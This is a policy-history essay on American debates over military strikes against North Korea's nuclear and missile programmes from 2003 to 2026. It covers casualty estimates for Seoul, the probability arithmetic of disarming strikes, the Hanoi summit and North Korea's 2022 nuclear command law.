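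Some of those signs were confusing. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and in July American officials confirmed that sensors on North Korea's borders were detecting more of it than usual. The gas did not seem to come from Yongbyon. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, relayed a newspaper report that it might come from a second plant deep in the mountains, in a country with perhaps 15,000 underground military sites. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) described the evidence as inconclusive, and a senior State Department official quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *Second nuclear facility possible in N. Korea* said there was no hard evidence of such a plant. Even so, American officials could not be sure that bombing the known plant would stop the reprocessing.

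In January 2004, Hecker became the first American to confirm that the rods were gone. Many of the canisters in the pond were open or missing. When he asked about the closed ones, his hosts let him pick one at random and had it opened under water, and it was empty.

### How many bombs

In the first half of 2003 most estimates of what the rods would yield were five or six bombs. By 2006 North Korea had also unloaded and reprocessed the fuel it put into the reactor when it restarted in February 2003. If the reactor made 6 kilograms of plutonium a year and each bomb used 6 kilograms, the total looks like this:

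| Source of plutonium | Amount | Bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected undeclared reprocessing before 1992 | 5–10 kg | 1–2 |
| The 8,000 stored rods, reprocessed in 2003 | 25–30 kg | 4–5 |
| The next load, reprocessed in 2005 | about 13 kg | 2 |
| Total | 43–53 kg | 7–9 |

Sigal's figure for 2006 is slightly higher, at eight to ten bombs' worth. A more economical design would also raise the number.

A government can do more with seven or more bombs than with one or two. Robert Einhorn, who had worked on non-proliferation for Clinton, said in Dawn's *Unusual US views on N. Korea puzzle* that a country with one or two bombs can only hint at a doomsday weapon that it might use if attacked. With half a dozen, it can test one and keep the rest. Carter, Perry and Shalikashvili worried that it might also sell some.

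### Why Bush did not strike

The United States let North Korea reprocess these rods, though in 1994 it had been determined to prevent that, by force if necessary. USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, noted that earlier determination when the freeze ended.

The war in Iraq was one reason. A raid on Yongbyon needed only a few aircraft, but the United States also had to be ready for the war that might follow, and most of the forces it would need were elsewhere. Just over half of the navy's surface forces were on deployment, including six of its 12 aircraft carriers, and most of those ships were in or near the Gulf, according to Brookings' *Time for Jaw-Jaw with North Korea*. With so little in reserve, the Pentagon might have had to threaten nuclear retaliation to deter an attack on the South. In Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003), recorded two weeks before the invasion of Iraq,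 Ashton Carter warned that North Korea might try to "dash across the finish line" while Washington was busy.

South Korea opposed a strike even more strongly than in 1994. Its president-elect, Roh Moo-hyun, said in January that his country could not "face or embrace war". Pritchard recalls him telling American visitors that he woke in a sweat every morning, wondering whether Bush had done something on his own. Public opinion had shifted too, with more than 53 per cent of South Koreans saying in a Gallup poll that they disliked the United States, up from 15 per cent in 1994. Carter told Frontline that the military option wasn't realistic until the allies had seen diplomacy fail.

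Seoul was still within range of about 500 North Korean heavy guns and 200 rocket launchers. American weapons had become more precise since 1994, but John Tilelli, a former commander of US forces in Korea, said planners had still not overcome the "tyranny of proximity".

North Korea might also have had a bomb to retaliate with. The intelligence agencies had been unsure in 1993, but by 2003 the CIA had concluded that North Korea possessed two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Can't Verify N. Korea Claim*. Arnold Kanter, an official under the first President Bush, had publicly called for a strike in 1994. In January 2003 he said that a strike had been "a risk worth running" in 1994 but that retaliation could now be catastrophic. McCain drew the opposite conclusion. He called force the last resort but refused to rule it out, because in a few years North Korea would have options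 that it did not yet have. Both men were right that North Korea was becoming more dangerous. But Kanter's argument is stronger for 2003, because the target was already shrinking and a strike would have run a greater risk for a smaller result.

### "No carrots, no sticks and no talks"

Bush's officials did not agree on a policy, let alone a strike. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeatedly tried to start talks. Dick Cheney, now vice president, worked to stop them, and in December 2003 he rejected a draft agreement, saying, "We don't negotiate with evil; we defeat it." One official heard "12 ideas and no consensus" at a meeting in January. At the end of 2004, another described the policy as "no carrots, no sticks and no talks".

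Neither camp seems to have pressed Bush to bomb Yongbyon. Cheney's allies mostly hoped that isolation would bring down the government. One official was willing to accept "a few more nuclear weapons" in the meantime, as long as the United States kept North Korea "in their box". This was close to an unannounced decision to accept a nuclear-armed North Korea.

The public threat of force came and went during 2003. In January Bush said he had no intention of invading, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer accused him of giving away the military option. In February North Korea warned that an attack on its nuclear sites would mean "total war", and the next day Bush told reporters that "All options are on the table", CBS News reported. By July Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had reportedly ordered a new secret war plan, according to Democracy Now!'s *North Korea May Have Built 2nd Nuke Plant*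 (2003). Perry warned that month that the United States and North Korea were on a path to war, perhaps within the year (San Jose Mercury News, 2003).

North Korea took the possibility of an attack seriously. Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker's group he worried that the Americans would use its findings as a pretext to attack, claiming that his country had crossed a red line. North Korea had finished the reprocessing six months earlier.

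### A missile on its launch pad

The main diplomatic effort was the six-party talks among the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia. At the talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons. The next day the US government publicly accused a bank in Macau, Banco Delta Asia, of laundering money for North Korea, and other banks began to avoid North Korean accounts. North Korea stayed away from the talks after November. The following spring it began preparing to launch a Taepodong-2, a missile with a range of up to 6,700 kilometres.

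In *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, published in *The Washington Post* on 22 June 2006, Carter and Perry (2006) proposed that the United States destroy North Korea's Taepodong missile before it could be launched. They wrote that North Korea had obtained six to eight bombs' worth of plutonium since 2003 and now wanted a missile to carry the bombs. They argued that one submarine-launched cruise missile with an ordinary explosive warhead would be enough, because the Taepodong was several storeys high, thin-skinned and full of fuel. If it flew, North Korean engineers would get the data to build more missiles and hide them in tunnels. They wanted the United States to warn Pyongyang first, so that the launch crew could leave, and to use no South Korean territory, since Seoul would "vigorously oppose" the plan.

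The later *TIME* version of the argument called the strike pre-emptive, but it would have been preventive, since North Korea was preparing a test rather than an attack. The choice of targets had also narrowed since 1994, when the same two men had planned to destroy the source of the plutonium. The new proposal was aimed at only one means of delivering it.

Perry had shelved the 1994 plan because he feared retaliation, but this time he and Carter thought that North Korea would probably only threaten war. They reasoned that the North had little reason to attack the South, which was helping it economically and would openly oppose the strike, and that a war would end Kim Jong-il's government within weeks. Cheney was unconvinced, and said that anyone launching a strike had "better be prepared to not just fire one shot" (Mannion, 2006, *Cheney Rebuffs Call For Pre-Emptive Strike On North Korean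 Missile Site*). The Washington Times (2006) objected that the plan depended on North Korea not firing the 11,000 guns it had aimed at Seoul. Others thought that only about 700 weapons could reach the city, but the objection holds with either figure.

O'Hanlon and Mochizuki (2006), in *Preemption and North Korea*, objected for different reasons. They argued that a missile test was less dangerous than the plutonium North Korea already had, and that a strike would isolate the United States and endanger its alliance with Seoul. They would have supported force against the two large unfinished reactors if North Korea tried to complete them, because those could make far more plutonium than the small one, but they wanted serious negotiations first to win over the neighbours. The unfinished reactors were a better target for a preventive strike because they were fixed, visible and not yet working.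 They were also some way from being a threat. When Hecker drove past the nearer of the two in 2004, its concrete was cracked and its steel tower badly corroded.

North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 July, and the Taepodong-2 failed. A strike in June would have risked a war to destroy a missile that failed on its own, though nobody could have known that then. Four days after the launches, Carter and Perry argued in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles* that even a failed launch yields useful data, that the next chance to strike would be riskier, and that the United States should hit any further test missile on its launch pad. Bush went to the Security Council instead, and China voted for a resolution condemning the launches.

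### The test of 9 October 2006

Early in October North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear device, and on the 9th it set one off underground. A week later American intelligence confirmed from radioactive debris in the air that the explosion had been nuclear. Its yield was less than one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had released about 15 kilotons. By most accounts North Korea had told China to expect about four. The most likely explanation for the low yield is that the device squeezed its plutonium less evenly or less quickly than its designers intended.

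The test proved that North Korea could build a device that produced a nuclear explosion, the second of the three abilities Hecker had listed in 2004. It did not establish whether the design was reliable, whether the device was small enough for a missile, or how many other devices North Korea had.

The test's low yield gave an attacker little assurance that North Korea's other bombs would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that North Korea had seven more devices, each with a one-in-three chance of working properly. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or about 94 per cent. A flaw common to all of them would lower that figure, but no attacker could count on such a flaw. North Korea might also have been able to deliver a bomb without a missile.

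PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Rules Out Military Attack on North Korea* records a press conference two days after the test, at which Bush himself raised the question of why he had used force against Iraq but not North Korea. He said that a president must try all diplomatic measures first, and that in Iraq he had already tried "resolution after resolution". This hardly explains the difference, since the United States had been negotiating with North Korea on and off for 13 years. The guns facing Seoul and the hidden plutonium explain it better.

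### Resolution 1718

The Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions on 14 October, before the Americans had confirmed the test. Paulus and Müller (2006), in *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, note that the resolution's preamble refers only to North Korea's claim to have carried one out. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718(2006)* banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods, froze the assets of those involved in its weapons programmes, and called on states to inspect cargo.

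The Council took these measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers steps short of armed force. It did not invoke Article 42, which permits military action, and it required a further decision for any additional measures. China and Russia, each with a veto, could therefore support the sanctions without giving Washington legal justification for a strike. North Korea's representative rejected the resolution and said that his government would treat more American pressure as a "declaration of war", according to UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test*.

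When Condoleezza Rice, Powell's successor, toured the region to urge strict enforcement, Roh told her he did not want to burn all his bridges with the North. Chinese officials refused to support anything meant to bring it to its knees. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its reactor in return for fuel and other aid. Bush wrote in his memoirs, "The pressure worked." The journalist Mike Chinoy disputes this in 38 North's *Bush on North Korea* (2010), pointing out that the talks resumed only after an American envoy granted the direct meeting North Korea wanted and agreed to discuss the frozen bank accounts. The timing supports him, since IAEA officials landed in Pyongyang the day after North Korea got its money back. The reactor closed in July, but North Korea kept the plutonium it had already separated, and outsiders did not know where it was.

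## 2009 to 2017: from a test device to an arsenal, and the last debate about striking

In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the six-party talks and expelled the IAEA inspectors who had returned to Yongbyon in 2007. It tested a second nuclear device on 25 May and carried out four more tests by September 2017.

| Date | Estimated yield, in kilotons |
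|---|---|
| 25 May 2009 | 2–5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 6–16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 7–16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 10–25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 108–250 |

Seismologists infer these yields from the size of the tremor, so their estimates depend on what they assume about the rock and the depth of the device. By 2013 North Korea was testing devices of very roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It called the test of January 2016 a hydrogen bomb, but few outsiders believed this because the explosion was too small. The September 2017 explosion was far larger. 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) gives the range in the last row and judges that the device was probably thermonuclear, meaning that a first nuclear explosion sets off fusion in a second stage.

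The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, roughly as the two-thirds power, so ten times the yield destroys about 4.6 times the area. That is still a large gain for a country with few warheads and inaccurate missiles, because a big warhead can destroy the middle of a city even if it lands a few kilometres off target.

### The attacks of 2010

In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean corvette *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility. In November North Korean artillery shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korean marines fired back, but Seoul did not bomb the batteries.

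Robert Gates, who had warned Congress about the North's programme as CIA director in 1992, was by then defence secretary. He wrote in his memoirs that South Korea's first plans for retaliation were disproportionate, and that he, President Obama and others spent days dissuading their counterparts. Bowers and Hiim, in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, call the two attacks pivotal because they suggested to South Korean policymakers that Washington would restrain them in a crisis. In 2012 Seoul announced its own system, Kill Chain, which is pre-emptive in the strict sense because it is meant to detect an imminent North Korean missile launch and destroy the launchers first. In 2016, after the North's fifth test, Seoul added a plan to strike the North's leaders in retaliation for any attack.

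The North Korean guns facing Seoul were probably enough to make the allies hold back in 2010, even without the North's bomb. The allies had also held back before it had a bomb, in 1968, when the North seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*, and in 1983, when its agents killed several South Korean ministers in Rangoon.

### More warheads, and trucks to carry them

The centrifuge hall that Hecker saw in November 2010 gave North Korea a second source of fissile material, so destroying the reactor would no longer cut off the supply. 38 North put the arsenal at 20 to 25 warheads by 2017. The reactor was small and had stood idle from 2007 to 2013, so it could hardly have made enough plutonium for that many. Enriched uranium probably supplied much of the increase. With more warheads, it was more likely that some would survive an attack.

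Mobile launchers improved that chance further. At a parade in April 2012, North Korea showed large missiles on trucks that a Chinese company had sold it as timber carriers. Such a truck can hide in a tunnel with its missile, drive out, fire and leave. By contrast, the Taepodong that Ashton Carter and Perry wanted to destroy in 2006 had stood on its launch pad in view of satellites.

Researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe Sangnam-ni as one of about 20 bases from which North Korea operates ballistic missiles. It houses the Hwasong-10, which has a range of more than 3,000 kilometres and can reach the American forces on Okinawa and Guam. That missile had failed repeatedly in flight, and the researchers thought newer types might replace it. Because of missiles like these, Japan also had a direct stake in any decision to strike.

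The launchers had weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (2017), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that North Korea had fired most of its missiles from fixed sites. Its engineers were still working on solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire sooner after leaving cover because they don't have to load liquid fuel. The country also had one submarine that might be able to launch a missile. Submarines of that type are hard to find when submerged and barely moving.

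On 4 and 28 July 2017, North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14, which 38 North thought could reach most of the United States. It tested a larger one, the Hwasong-15, in late November. All three missiles flew almost straight up and came down in the sea near Japan, so the tests did not show that a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. Four years later, the Hwasong-15 had still flown only once, according to *Proactively Countering North Korea’s Advancing Nuclear Threats* (Garlauskas 2021).

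Even so, an American president who ordered a strike would have been betting a city that the missile didn't work.

### The argument over a "bloody nose"

During 2017 American officials came to believe that they were running out of time. According to the Congressional Research Service, they judged that North Korea would probably be able to hit the continental United States with a nuclear missile in 2018. A strike before then would risk a terrible war in Asia, but not the loss of an American city. In August President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury".

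Officials were said to be considering one idea that newspapers called a "bloody nose" strike. The United States would hit a single target, such as a launch site, hard enough to show that it was serious but lightly enough that Kim Jong-un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, would not think his rule was at stake and would choose not to retaliate.

General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July that he could imagine military options against North Korea but could not imagine allowing it a weapon that could land on Denver. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, had written that the United States could tolerate North Korean nuclear weapons as it had tolerated Soviet ones. H. R. McMaster, who held the same post under Trump, replied on television that he doubted whether classical deterrence theory applied to a government so brutal to its own people.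 Critics attacked this argument the most. Senator Lindsey Graham said Trump had told him that if thousands had to die in a war to stop Kim, they would die "over there".

South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, declared that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent. Seoul and Washington were further apart than they had been in 1994. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Seoul had lived with the threat of devastation for decades, so North Korea's nuclear weapons changed less for South Koreans than the new missiles did for Americans. The benefit of a strike had therefore risen mainly for Washington.

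Some in Washington also opposed a strike. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, told an interviewer in August that "there's no military solution here, they got us" (quoted in Anderson and Press, *Lost Seoul?*, 2025). Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, expected a war to involve "probably the worst kind of fighting in most people's lifetimes", though he and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, never ruled out military action. Representatives Gallego and Lieu, both military veterans, warned in *It Is Not Time to Bomb North Korea* that hundreds of thousands of people would die within days.

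The best-known objection came from Victor Cha, who had worked on Korea in George W. Bush's White House and was Trump's choice for ambassador to Seoul. He opposed a limited "bloody nose" strike in private and lost the post. In *The Washington Post* in January 2018, he asked how a strike could deter Kim from retaliating if nothing but a strike could deter him. A limited strike works only on a leader who holds back when he would lose more by fighting, and such a leader can also be deterred from firing a missile at Denver without a strike.

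Cha's argument refutes McMaster's claim, but not every case for a strike. Someone could believe that Kim would not throw away his rule over one lost launch site and still expect him to use a long-range missile for blackmail. American intelligence officials thought he might try to push US troops off the peninsula once he could hit the American mainland. He might also sell what he had, since North Korea had already helped Syria build a reactor. These were reasonable fears about a calculating government, but a single strike would have done little about them, because Kim would have kept his bombs and most of his missiles and had more reason to want them.

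The plan also required Kim to recognise that the strike was limited while it was happening. 38 North argued that North Korea's leaders might mistake an attack on missile sites for an attempt to remove the Kim family, and fire nuclear weapons as a last act. They had some reason to fear this, because almost every major American campaign since 1991 had opened with intense strikes on radars, communications and leaders, as Press (2019) observes in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*. A commander in Pyongyang who heard that a cruise missile had hit a launch site would have had to judge quickly, with poor information, whether more were coming.

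A milder option was to shoot down North Korea's test missiles in flight. American warships near Korea carried interceptors designed for shorter-range missiles, not intercontinental ones. A public miss would have weakened confidence in American defences when allies most needed it.

Outsiders still don't know how seriously the White House considered a limited strike. In February 2018 Susan Thornton, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that as far as she understood there was no "bloody nose" strategy.

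### The Joint Staff's letter

Lieu and Gallego had asked the Pentagon what a war would involve. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont, vice director of the Joint Staff, answered in a letter dated 27 October 2017, which became public on 4 November. He wrote that only a ground invasion could "locate and destroy – with complete certainty" every part of North Korea's nuclear weapons programmes, according to The Japan Times' *Pentagon says securing North Korean nukes require U.S. ground invasion* (2017). The BBC's *Joint Chiefs say invasion 'only way' to totally disarm N Korea* reports that he also said "even the roughest" casualty figures would be extremely difficult to calculate.

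Dumont's standard was complete certainty, which is very high, and he did not rule out that air strikes could do some damage. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service thought bombing might set the programme back several years. But little was known about how many warheads North Korea had or where it kept them, and many of the likely sites were underground, so the United States would not have known what an air campaign had missed.

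An invasion could settle that question, but it could not come as a surprise. The United States had 28,500 troops in South Korea. In *Rep Lieu Releases Letter from Former Deputy Commander of US Forces Korea* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2017), Lieutenant General Jan-Marc Jouas described them as "vastly outnumbered" and expected South Koreans to do the overwhelming majority of the fighting. South Korean sources said that up to 690,000 more Americans might come in wartime. Even a fraction of that number would need weeks or months to arrive, and the North would see them arriving.

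In 1994 General Luck had worried that sending reinforcements might provoke a conventional attack, and by 2017 it might have provoked a nuclear one. The only method that could find every weapon would also have given North Korea the most time to use them.

### What a war would cost

Published estimates of how many people would die in a war ranged from a few thousand to several million, largely because analysts assumed different kinds of war. The Congressional Research Service and 38 North both published figures in 2017. The most detailed work on North Korea's artillery came later, in the RAND study *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett, 2020) and in Anderson and Press's model.

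| Estimate | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 | Conventional weapons only, up to 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul, first days of a war | 30,000–300,000 dead |
| Barnett, 2020 | About 320 heavy guns and rocket launchers fire 14,000 rounds at Seoul in an hour | 87,600–130,000 casualties, including 6,620–10,680 dead |
| Anderson and Press, 2025 | Long-range artillery fires at Seoul during a crisis until allied forces destroy it or its crews give up | About 2,600 dead |
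| 38 North, 2017 | 25 nuclear weapons of 15–25 kilotons fired at Seoul and Tokyo, of which 20 to 80 per cent detonate | 400,000 to about 2 million dead |

The Congressional Research Service's casualty estimate was the most quoted but had the weakest basis. The Dupuy Institute complained in *The CRS Casualty Estimates* (2017) that the service seemed to have done no analysis of its own and had relied on sources such as Reuters and CNN.

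The assumed rate of fire is also hard to believe. According to RAND, North Korea has 432 large rocket launchers that can reach Seoul from the border, and each fires at most 22 rockets before it has to reload. If all of them fired a full load at once, they would launch about 9,500 rockets and then need a long pause to reload. Anderson and Press think only about 162 would be in position and working, which would reduce the total to about 3,600 rockets. The heavy guns that can also reach the city would add little, because each fires only two rounds every five minutes.

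Barnett's study covers five scenarios, with casualties from about 4,500 to more than 200,000. In the hour-long attack on Seoul, only about one casualty in twelve dies, though headlines often reported the study's casualty figures as deaths. In the worst scenario, 5,700 guns fire 385,000 rounds in an hour. That fire must be spread along the whole border, since most of the guns cannot reach Seoul, though International Business Times placed the entire barrage in the city.

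Anderson and Press reach a much lower figure by modelling the attack minute by minute. They assume that each shell kills a tenth of the people within ten metres, or about one person in neighbourhoods with almost 32,000 people per square kilometre. The ten-metre radius is cautious, because evidence from the London Blitz, Sarajevo and Gaza implies only three to six metres. They also assume that a quarter of the shells are duds, as at Yeonpyeong.

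In Anderson and Press's model, the first volley kills more than 2,000 people almost immediately. After ten minutes, a third of the population is under cover and allied rockets start to hit the North Korean guns, whose positions are mostly known. The next large volley comes 35 minutes after the first and is much smaller. When Anderson and Press varied all their main assumptions together, 90 per cent of the results fell between 470 and 3,887 deaths.

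They left out the injured, chemical weapons and the towns along the border. They also assumed the allies had their 2024 weapons, so the toll in 2017 would presumably have been higher. Even so, their work suggests that the threat to Seoul that had influenced every American decision since 1994 was smaller than most officials believed. Deaths in Seoul fall to between 700 and 1,100 if the allies strike the guns first, which is dangerous because it gives the allies a motive to attack in a crisis.

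Nuclear weapons made the size of the artillery threat less important. In 38 North's lowest case, only five of the 25 weapons explode, killing about 400,000 people, or some 80,000 each. At the higher yields of the 2017 test, its estimates range from 1.3 to 3.8 million deaths. Whether to strike North Korea therefore depended on how many weapons would survive.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

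If an attacker has probability p of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all N weapons is pᴺ, and on average N(1 − p) survive.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 | All of 25 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 78% | 61% |

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, an average of 2.5 out of 50 would survive, and the chance of destroying all 50 would be only 8 per cent. With the 25 weapons that 38 North assumed, an average of 1.25 would survive. If every surviving weapon reached a city and killed 80,000 people, the expected toll would be 100,000. To have a nine-in-ten chance of destroying all 25, the attacker would need a 99.6 per cent chance of destroying each one.

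A weapon that survives a strike may still fail. 38 North notes that a missile with a 96 per cent chance of getting through each of five stages, from launch to detonation, works only 82 per cent of the time. North Korea's missiles were much less reliable than that. But if an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 weapons, and each survivor had only a one in three chance of working, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would still be about 57 per cent.

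The value of p depends on both finding a weapon and hitting it. Hitting is easier to improve, since two shots that each have a 90 per cent chance of success have a 99 per cent chance together. But more shots don't help against a weapon the attacker hasn't found. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding each weapon, p cannot exceed 80 per cent however accurate the missiles are, and the chance of destroying all 25 is below half of one per cent.

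In reality the outcomes would not be independent. Several launchers may share a tunnel, so missing one entrance would leave all of them intact. If the plan leaked, North Korea could move every launcher out of its base the night before. If planners misjudged the depth of the tunnels, many attacks would fail at once.

If the 50 weapons are stored in ten tunnels of five, and a strike on each tunnel has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all five weapons and otherwise destroys none, the chance of complete success rises from 8 to 60 per cent. The average number of survivors is still 2.5, but any failure now leaves at least five. In the extreme case, the outcome depends on a single fact, such as whether a spy has warned Pyongyang, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 50 weapons and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none.

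For a given p, shared causes make a clean strike more likely than the formula suggests, and leave more bombs intact when a strike fails. This favours an attacker who regards one surviving bomb as nearly as bad as ten, but makes no difference to one who cares only about the expected number of surviving bombs. Neither would have much reason for confidence, because nobody can measure p beforehand, and an error in estimating it would probably apply to every target.

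All of North Korea's weapons also share a command system. Press points out that a country has far fewer command posts and communication links than launchers, and that even delaying orders gives an attacker time to destroy more missiles. Kim could guard against this by letting officers fire without orders from Pyongyang. Bowers and Hiim list this as a step the North might take, and warn that it would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

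### Better sensors, and trucks that move

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that disarming strikes were becoming easier, a case they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having a lot of them. Lieber and Press argued that improved accuracy had made hardening ineffective. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

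Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, sets out two further steps in the argument. When warheads do not miss, an attacker can aim several at one target without the first explosion wrecking the rest, a serious problem during the Cold War. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to cause little fallout, so far fewer civilians would die. That might make a first strike more tempting.

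Weapons are also getting harder to hide. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors can now monitor an area continuously, whereas older satellites took occasional snapshots, and artificial intelligence helps analysts sift the results. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover and concluded that its mobile launchers were vulnerable. Ludvik objected that readers might apply this conclusion to Russia or China, which are far larger. That objection doesn't apply to North Korea, which is small and has American aircraft and ships nearby.

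The rise from 9 to 90 per cent has limited bearing on Korea, however. It applies to nuclear warheads fired at silos whose positions the attacker knows, and North Korea relied mainly on trucks and tunnels. To use such warheads, an American president would have had to start a nuclear war next to South Korea and China. Ludvik found that governments that had considered preventive strikes on nuclear arsenals strongly preferred conventional weapons.

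Mobile launchers remain hard to find and destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's, even in open desert. Sensors are much better now, but Press still called finding concealed mobile forces "a major challenge" in 2019. An attacker who spots a launcher must also track it until a weapon arrives, and a cruise missile fired from 800 kilometres away takes about an hour.

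Tunnels hide the truck for most of that time. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* explains that satellites can spot debris from digging, power lines, and roads wide enough for launchers. An attacker might so know where many tunnels are and try to seal them, but it would not know which ones held missiles or whether it had found every exit.

Decoys are cheaper still. Suppose North Korea has 25 real launchers and 75 convincing dummies, and the attacker can hit 80 targets in the first wave. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, an average of five real launchers will escape that wave, even if every shot hits.

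Lieber and Press were probably right that such arsenals are becoming more vulnerable. But they did not claim that the United States could count on finding every North Korean launcher, and a disarming strike would require something very close to that. A weaker state can also respond to each improvement in its opponent's capabilities. Bowers and Hiim describe North Korea as already redesigning its forces in response to South Korea's ability to strike them.

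Ludvik adds that small nuclear powers have often had arsenals that a stronger enemy might have destroyed. He considered past crises between such states and great powers capable of striking first, and none ended in a disarming strike. He credits this mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography.

The same technology gives North Korea a reason to fire early. A government that thinks its launchers may be destroyed within the day has little to gain by holding them back. Press wrote in 2019 that it would be surprising if a major conventional war in Korea did not become nuclear.

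## 2018 to 2026: from disarmament to deterrence

In June 2018, nine months after North Korea's largest nuclear test, Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore. Kim promised to work towards the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, and Trump promised security guarantees and suspended large military exercises with South Korea. They set no dates and did not agree on what denuclearisation meant.

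Kim had already announced an end to nuclear tests, and his engineers had dynamited the entrances to two tunnels at the test site. The demolition was easy to reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), North Korea began restoring the tunnels in 2022, and by 2025 American military intelligence judged that the country could carry out a seventh test whenever it chose. It had not done so by October 2026.

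### What Yongbyon was worth at Hanoi

The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterwards that his country had offered to dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon permanently, with American experts watching (CNN, *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions at summit*, 2019). In return it wanted relief from five of the 11 sets of UN sanctions, according to WNYC's *In Rare News Conference, North Korea Offers Its Own Version* (2019). Trump told reporters that the North Koreans had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety", according to the White House transcript.

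The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The five sets of sanctions dated from 2016 and 2017 and included the bans on exporting coal, textiles and seafood and the limits on importing oil. Lifting them would have left the older bans on arms and nuclear technology in place but removed most of the economic pressure.

The other disagreement was over what North Korea would give up. Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, wanted North Korea to include its nuclear sites outside Yongbyon, its missiles and its warheads, according to the Inquirer's *Trump says North Korea demanded too much during talks* (2019). An American official said Trump had challenged Kim to "go all in". The Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) says this suggests he may have raised his demands during the meeting. North Korea had not agreed to declare its stocks of plutonium, uranium and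 warheads, or the sites where it kept them.

In 1994 a freeze at Yongbyon stopped all the plutonium production that outsiders knew about. By 2019, dismantling the whole site would have ended plutonium production and some uranium enrichment, but left North Korea with its bombs and any enrichment plants elsewhere. American negotiators, like American bomber crews, could identify Yongbyon but could not tell how much of the programme it represented.

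There was still a case for accepting, because North Korea would have needed years to rebuild the plants and has greatly expanded its production since. But Washington could not easily have reversed its own concession. Once the Security Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them.

### The 2022 law and strikes on the leadership

An attacker who cannot find every launcher may still hope to kill the only person who can order a launch. South Korea and the United States have practised such leadership strikes in joint exercises. In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law that seems partly intended to deter them. Under the law, Kim keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers his command of them, his forces must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance (Davenport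 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

Suppose that k is the chance that a strike kills Kim before he can give an order, a is the chance of a nuclear reply if he dies, and b is the chance of one if he survives. The overall chance of a nuclear reply is

ka + (1 − k)b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strike has an 80 per cent chance of killing Kim, and that he would fire 90 per cent of the time if he survived. If nobody else can order a launch, a is zero and the overall risk is 18 per cent, which is already very high. If his officers would carry out the plan half the time, the risk rises to 58 per cent. If they would fire as readily as he would, the risk is 90 per cent whether or not the strike kills him.

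"Automatically" could still mean that a person decides to launch. Ankit Panda, an American specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that Kim may have designated a senior official to authorise a launch if he is killed. There may also be no such plan, since a dictator who worries about coups has good reason not to let anyone else fire his nuclear weapons. But an attacker cannot check, and even a modest chance that officers would obey a launch order makes a strike on Kim much more dangerous.

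The law's trigger is also broader than Kim's death. It covers danger to the command system, which American air campaigns usually attack at the start. Planners who did not intend to kill Kim could therefore meet the condition by accident.

Other clauses let North Korea use nuclear weapons first, for example if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack" on important targets is coming, or to take "the initiative in war". Davenport doubts that the law would restrain Kim, since the parliament is largely symbolic. The law is better read as a warning to the United States and South Korea.

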